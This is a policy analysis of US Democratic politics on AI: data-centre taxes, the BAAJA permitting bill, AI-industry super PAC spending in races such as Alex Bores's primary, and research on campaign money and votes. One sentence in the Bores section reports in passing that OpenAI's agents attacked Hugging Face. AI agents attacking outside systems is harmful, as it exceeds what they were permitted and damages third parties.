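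Both sides claim to want a neutral tax system. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that immediate deduction is not a subsidy, and companies do already deduct wages immediately. Critics reply that workers pay income and payroll tax on those wages, while an investment deducted immediately can be close to untaxed. The critics have a good case for changing the rule for all equipment, but a weaker one for treating servers differently from factory robots.

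Wyden wants to go further and tax data centres' revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a low single-digit rate, with the money going first to people harmed by AI. Unlike the depreciation change, this would raise money every year. But a tax on revenue is owed regardless of costs. At 4%, a data centre with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in profit would owe $4 million, or 40% of its profit. At the 10% rate that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed, it would owe all of its profit. The largest companies could probably pass much of the tax on to customers, while smaller operators might close.

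### Unions, states and technology districts

A pause on data-centre construction would put members of building unions out of work first. Labour organisations backed BAAJA, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote it, expects it to create more than 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Electricians can spend years building data centres, but unionised actors and call-centre staff may lose work to the software that runs in them. The AFL-CIO represents both groups, so it can more easily demand protections at work than take a side on construction.

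States offer tax breaks to data centres because each one fears losing investment to its neighbours. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* argues that this takes money from schools, which depend heavily on property tax. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would impose a federal tax equal to whatever large AI data centres receive in state and local incentives, so if a state offered $50 million, that amount would go to the federal government. This would stop the competition between states, but not competition from other countries.

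A slowdown would also shrink the revenue Democrats hope to spend on programmes such as retraining. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon wants to tax data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour they use, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. That revenue would grow much more slowly if building paused. The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion, or $18.2 billion after accounting for lower investment and a smaller economy.

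Lawmakers from technology districts have resisted higher taxes on data centres less than one might expect. Suzan DelBene, a former Microsoft executive who represents suburbs of Seattle, co-sponsored a House bill to deny bonus depreciation to data centres above 50 megawatts. She also joined two California Democrats and a Florida Republican in asking the Treasury whether companies were claiming research credits for data-centre costs. These positions cost her constituents' employers fairly little, whereas a construction pause would cost them far more. Ted Lieu of California has warned that blocking data centres locally would push the facilities abroad. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes Lieu as the frontrunner to chair a select committee on AI.

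### Whether electricity really unites the party

Electricity is an easier issue for Democrats than jobs or frontier AI. Families see the bill every month, the companies that should pay are easy to name, and charging them costs the Treasury nothing. Democrats also don't have to predict what AI will be able to do in 2030. Helping displaced workers is expensive and relies on evidence that economists still dispute, and Democrats have already split over frontier AI.

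The votes since the election support only a narrow version of this claim. The Senate passed BAAJA on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with support from 14 Democrats and Angus King, an independent who sits with them. The House passed it on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour and 165 against. Reporters expected Trump to sign it.

Most of the Democratic opponents did not object to charging data centres. Maria Cantwell and Alex Padilla worried about tribal sovereignty and environmental law. Jeff Merkley of Oregon said the bill would bring "a flood of natural gas for data centers". He and Wyden wanted to wait until January, when Democrats could write a better bill, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Supporters thought the current deal was good enough. The leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of House moderates, said it would lower bills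 and put "the toughest restrictions" on data centres, according to Townhall's *Huge Legacy Piece for Trump* (2026).

Senate Democrats who shared this principle still split over BAAJA. Schumer voted to advance it, while Chris Van Hollen, who ran against him for the Senate leadership, voted against advancing it, although he had introduced his own bill in January to make technology companies pay more for the grid. Kelly, whose fund was meant to stop AI from raising electricity bills, also voted against advancing BAAJA. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists both Van Hollen and Kelly, and campaign opponents could use its headline against them.

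There has been no comparable vote on job displacement, so the party's divisions on it are harder to measure. Schumer and Warren both signed on to Wyden's benefits bill in October, which suggests that Democrats could agree on better unemployment insurance even while they disagree about robot taxes and a shorter working week. If Trump signs BAAJA, the new majority will inherit a rule that makes data centre companies pay, and will face the harder question of how many more data centres it wants them to build.

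## AI-industry money in Democratic campaigns

While Democrats were writing their AI plans, the industry spent millions of dollars on election campaigns, promoting some of these Democrats and attacking one. Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. People connected with OpenAI fund Leading the Future, which wants light national rules. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has close ties to Anthropic. By autumn 2026, the two networks had spent about $60 million on congressional races, a little over half of it for or against Democrats.

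### Who pays for the two networks

In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million network to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties. The network's chief aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracking project by the writer Molly White. Its lead committee funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. The network also has a non-profit, which does not have to name its donors. The cryptocurrency industry had already built a similar network, Fairshake, and the two share a strategist.

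Four people gave almost all of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

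Leading the Future said it had raised over $125 million in 2025, but its lead committee's report to the FEC (2026) shows receipts of $50.3 million between August and the end of December. The non-profit may hold some of the difference, and donors had promised some of it but not yet given it. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

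Public First started a few months after its rival. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network's non-profit parent, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

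Journalists at first treated Anthropic's money as campaign funding, as in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred Public First Action from spending its gift on federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election at any level.

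The restriction limits election spending less than it seems to. Tax rules bar a non-profit of this kind from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must account for less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost as much on elections from other people's gifts. Voters cannot identify most of those other donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it directly from the non-profit, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The publicly known donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the network's lead super PAC, and several of the company's researchers.

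| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | One light federal framework in place of state rules | Mandatory safeguards, with states free to pass their own |
| Spent for Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Spent against Democrats | $8.2 million, all on one candidate | None |
| Spent for Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Spent against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
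| Races | 50 | 14 |

The spending figures are from Citation Needed and its companion page, Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Leading the Future has two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance law, complained to the FEC that the two had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, the public can see who paid for the ads but not which firms made them.

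Meta has concentrated on the states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracking website, lists one Meta committee for Texas races and one for Illinois, along with two dormant ones of $45 million and $20 million. Their combined spending was only $1.9 million. These figures are hard to check against federal filings because committees working on state races mostly report to state authorities. Cryptocurrency companies spent more than either AI network. By the end of March they had put $189 million into the midterms, compared with $60 million from AI and Big Tech companies, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026).

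### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. He was lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI developers, and ran for Congress in a wealthy, safely Democratic Manhattan district. His platform included mandatory incident reporting, independent safety tests and a possible kill switch. He lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by about 39% to 35%.

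| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network) | Support Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Support Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety advocates | Support Bores | $2.5 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future network) | Oppose Bores | $8.2 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Support Lasher | At least $10 million |

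The figures for the two large AI networks come from filings up to 1 December, and the rest come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Earlier counts put Jobs and Democracy's spending at $12 million or $13 million. The total is about $39 million for one party's nomination in one district, not far below the British limit of roughly $45 million for a party's whole general election campaign.

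The ads against Bores were mainly about Palantir, the data company where he used to work and whose employees had given to his campaign. Leading the Future's own backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Think Big also called Bores's legislation "ideological", as Common Dreams reported. In other races, the networks' ads rarely mentioned AI. One that supported Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, praised her for "standing up to big pharma". Most voters want stricter AI rules, so a network that wants lighter ones has an obvious reason to advertise on other issues, but a candidate who wins after such ads has no mandate for light regulation.

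The result is hard to read as a victory for OpenAI's side over Anthropic's, because pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much on Bores as Think Big spent against him. If Bloomberg's money counts on the other side, spending was nearly even, at about $21 million for Bores and at least $18 million against him or for Lasher. Lasher was also endorsed by Governor Kathy Hochul and by Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. In a low-turnout primary among committed Democrats, those endorsements may have mattered more than another week of television advertising.

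Leading the Future may even have helped Bores, the candidate it attacked. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the network entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the vote. Polls showed him nine points behind in April and either within four points or ahead in May. The attacks brought him national press coverage and prompted much of the money spent on his behalf. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This does not prove that he would have done worse without the attacks, because underdogs often gain as voters get to know them.

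Beating Bores was only part of the purpose. Fairshake had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, which showed other politicians the risk of opposing the crypto industry. Leading the Future may have hoped for the same effect, but there is little sign of it among House Democrats. In July Ted Lieu co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and in September 107 members signed the letter demanding votes on AI safeguards. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave Democrats a new reason to speak up. Any deterrent effect on state legislators would also be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills they decide not to write.

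The network had little reason to celebrate Lasher's win. He promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

### Valerie Foushee and North Carolina's 4th district

Public First backed the outsider in New York but the incumbent in North Carolina. Valerie Foushee, who represents the area around Durham, faced a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in the March 2026 Democratic primary and won. Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of the Public First network's three super PACs, spent $1.62 million supporting Foushee, nearly half of what the three had disclosed spending by mid-April.

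Three months earlier, Hakeem Jeffries had made Foushee a co-chair of his AI commission. The network may have wanted to keep in Congress a member who had said at the commission's launch that she favoured enforceable rules. It may also have wanted the gratitude of someone who would help write the party's policy. The evidence fits either motive, and the network could easily have had both.

Progressives see a third motive. The Lever, an investigative news site, argued in an article that Truthout republished in September that the network was as ready to protect establishment Democrats as to fight Leading the Future. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both want many more data centres, whose construction the party's left wants to slow. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future also spent over $1 million on Melissa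 Bean, a moderate in Illinois who defeated several Democrats to her left. But data centres are a weak explanation for the Foushee spending, since the network behind it spent nine times as much on Bores, who wanted to tax the use of AI and the shares of frontier companies.

### Donations to the commission's leaders

The Lever's main finding was that the five-member commission was full of Democrats who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors, but its evidence covers only three of the five. It cites no donations to Lieu or Frank Pallone, and criticises Lieu for his antitrust record and his earlier warnings against regulating AI too heavily.

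The Lever's figure of $1.6 million for Foushee matches the filings, which show $1.62 million. Its claims about Josh Gottheimer need more care. Leading the Future endorsed him in April although he had no primary challenger, and OpenAI's chief congressional lobbyist gave him a modest sum. But Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists 16 Democrats whom the committee spent money to support, and Gottheimer is not among them. Public First Action also courted him, running television ads in New Jersey that said the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ads did not tell anyone how to vote, the non-profit could treat them as public education, the purpose for which Anthropic gave its money.

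Zoe Lofgren's support came from Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor. He and his wife gave $14,000 to her campaign, the most a couple can give one candidate for a primary and a general election, and $44,000 to her victory fund, a kind of committee that usually shares what it raises with party organisations. The Lever calls Conway a top backer of Leading the Future, but the filings show only one gift from him, $500,000 to Think Big, which is less than 1% of what the network's super PACs raised.

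The article includes no reply to these findings from any of the five. The House has not voted on rules for frontier developers, so their later record consists of statements and bills. In June, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer rejected Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's draft, although its preemption of state laws was close to Leading the Future's main goal. The network had just backed Obernolte as a "proven legislative champion", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Gottheimer opposed the draft even though the network had endorsed him two months earlier. Foushee's position suited Public First, which wants to protect state laws, but it also suited the unions and civil rights groups that had been pressing the commission.

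Lofgren was cautious about regulation before this election. In August 2024 she publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill much tougher than the state's current law. Conway's latest gifts can't have caused her views, though her views may explain why he likes her.

The party's leaders also receive money from the industry. Jeffries's campaign took $104,300 from AI companies and executives this election cycle, and Katherine Clark, his deputy, took $96,000, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, took $108,887. Donors gave Jeffries and Johnson almost the same amount, probably because they want to be on good terms with whoever runs the House.

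Think Big's spending is more revealing than the leaders' totals because several of the Democrats it supported sit on committees that could affect its donors. Yvette Clarke and Rob Menendez sit on Energy and Commerce. Jimmy Panetta and Steven Horsford sit on Ways and Means, which writes tax bills. Joe Morelle is the senior Democrat on House Administration, which deals with campaign finance.

Conway has since tried a friendlier approach. In September, the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, he launched Project Blueprint, a policy group meant to repair relations between the AI industry and the Democrats. It hired Jay Carney, Barack Obama's former press secretary, who later worked for Amazon. If Project Blueprint writes proposals and finds staff for Democrats, it will be giving them the kind of help that Labour accepted from the Tony Blair Institute, and most of that work would not appear in election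 filings.

### What researchers have found about money and votes

The best evidence that donors get something in return comes from an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A campaigning organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would be told that the visitors were donors. The rest were told only that the visitors were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices knew about the donations.

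Because what each office knew was randomly assigned, differences between the offices cannot explain the result. But the experiment measured meetings, and a legislator can meet a donor and still vote against him. Studies of votes have often found little effect. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of them, and in three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction.

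These studies have to distinguish contributions that change votes from contributions that reward them. Legislators who already oppose regulation attract money from companies that oppose it, so money and votes would be correlated even if the money had no effect. Thomas Stratmann addressed this problem in 2002 by comparing how the same House members voted in 1991 and 1998 on loosening the rules that kept banks out of other financial businesses. Members became about eight percentage points more likely to vote the banking industry's way for every $10,000 increase in its contributions to them. This method controls for members' fixed opinions, but a bank may still give more to a member it can see changing his mind.

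Campaign money may matter most before a vote. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already agreed with the donor. On AI, a bill could die because no committee member spent time on it, or a clause could survive because one did, and roll-call votes would not show that influence.

Companies can also exert influence through non-profits. In a 2021 study of federal rule-making, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that soon after a non-profit received money from a corporate foundation, it became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments tended to resemble the company's. That is a reason to compare Public First Action's proposals with Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's gifts cannot pay for election ads.

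The access findings fit Leading the Future's autumn spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. They may be right, but helping candidates who are sure to win cannot change who sits in Congress, so the spending makes more sense as a way to earn goodwill from people who will be there in January.

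### Anthropic's interest in the rules

The donors who want stricter rules also have money at stake. Anthropic, for example, could gain from regulation. It already tests its models and publishes safety reports, so a law requiring this would raise its costs less than those of rivals that do not. It also asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against competitors who train their models on the outputs of American ones, both of which would hold back Chinese developers that sell cheaper systems.

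The Lever says that Anthropic supported California's safety law only after helping to weaken it. In July the company called its policy framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker", but Charlie Bullock thought the draft bill it sent Congress in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

However, Anthropic wants the government to be able to slow or block dangerous models, and its own would be among the first officials examined. The Trump administration has already forced it once to suspend its most advanced models. A company interested only in profit could more simply have joined Brockman and Andreessen in asking for light rules. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and its employees have given their own money to the cause. They also own shares in Anthropic, which is preparing to sell stock to the public, so their fortunes depend on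 the company staying in business under whatever rules they help pass.

Democrats risk treating Anthropic's proposals as the safety position and OpenAI's as the industry position. A legislator who heard only from the two networks might think the choice was between one light federal law and a somewhat stricter one, although unions, civil rights groups and supporters of a pause want other things. Even if every donor is sincere, Public First's money also helps Anthropic commercially by making it look like the responsible company to politicians who may one day buy its products for the government.

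### Voters and the groups' letter

Leading the Future got poor results from its most expensive general-election spending. Most of the candidates it supported in close races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina for whom the network had spent more than $5 million. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California who lost his seat. A Democrat can therefore now expect opposition from either the AI industry or its critics.

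Outside money in general often backed losing candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated that 44% of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent on general-election races backed the winner, compared with 54% in primaries. Large sums go to the closest races, where about half of the money is bound to back the loser. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races (69%), but this does not show that the money decided them, because donors like to back likely winners.

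In an exit poll, apparently NBC's, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. Because the question combined the two subjects, many of them may have been thinking about data centre construction near their homes. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In October, two-thirds of registered voters wanted more regulation. A legislator who sides with the donors against these majorities takes a risk at the next election, but only if voters notice, and few people follow the wording of a preemption clause.

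In November, more than 50 groups wrote to Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer to demand that committee chairs refuse super PAC money from the AI industry, naming Leading the Future. Bolden reported that one organiser said voters had "resoundingly rejected" letting AI executives write their own rules. That overstates what the election showed, since Democrats also ran on prices and on Trump.

The condition on money is hard to apply because super PACs buy their own ads and a candidate cannot stop them. A would-be chair can only disown the support, as Lasher did after benefiting from attacks on his opponent. Applied strictly, the condition would not affect Lofgren, whose money from Conway went directly to her campaign and victory fund.

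Brad Carson's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was also one of the four groups that led the letter effort, which was awkward because Carson was asking Democrats to shun one super PAC network while he ran its rival. The request may still be a good one, since Leading the Future wants to remove state protections and Public First does not. But a consistent rule would cover both networks, and Foushee would have to answer for the $1.62 million spent on her behalf.
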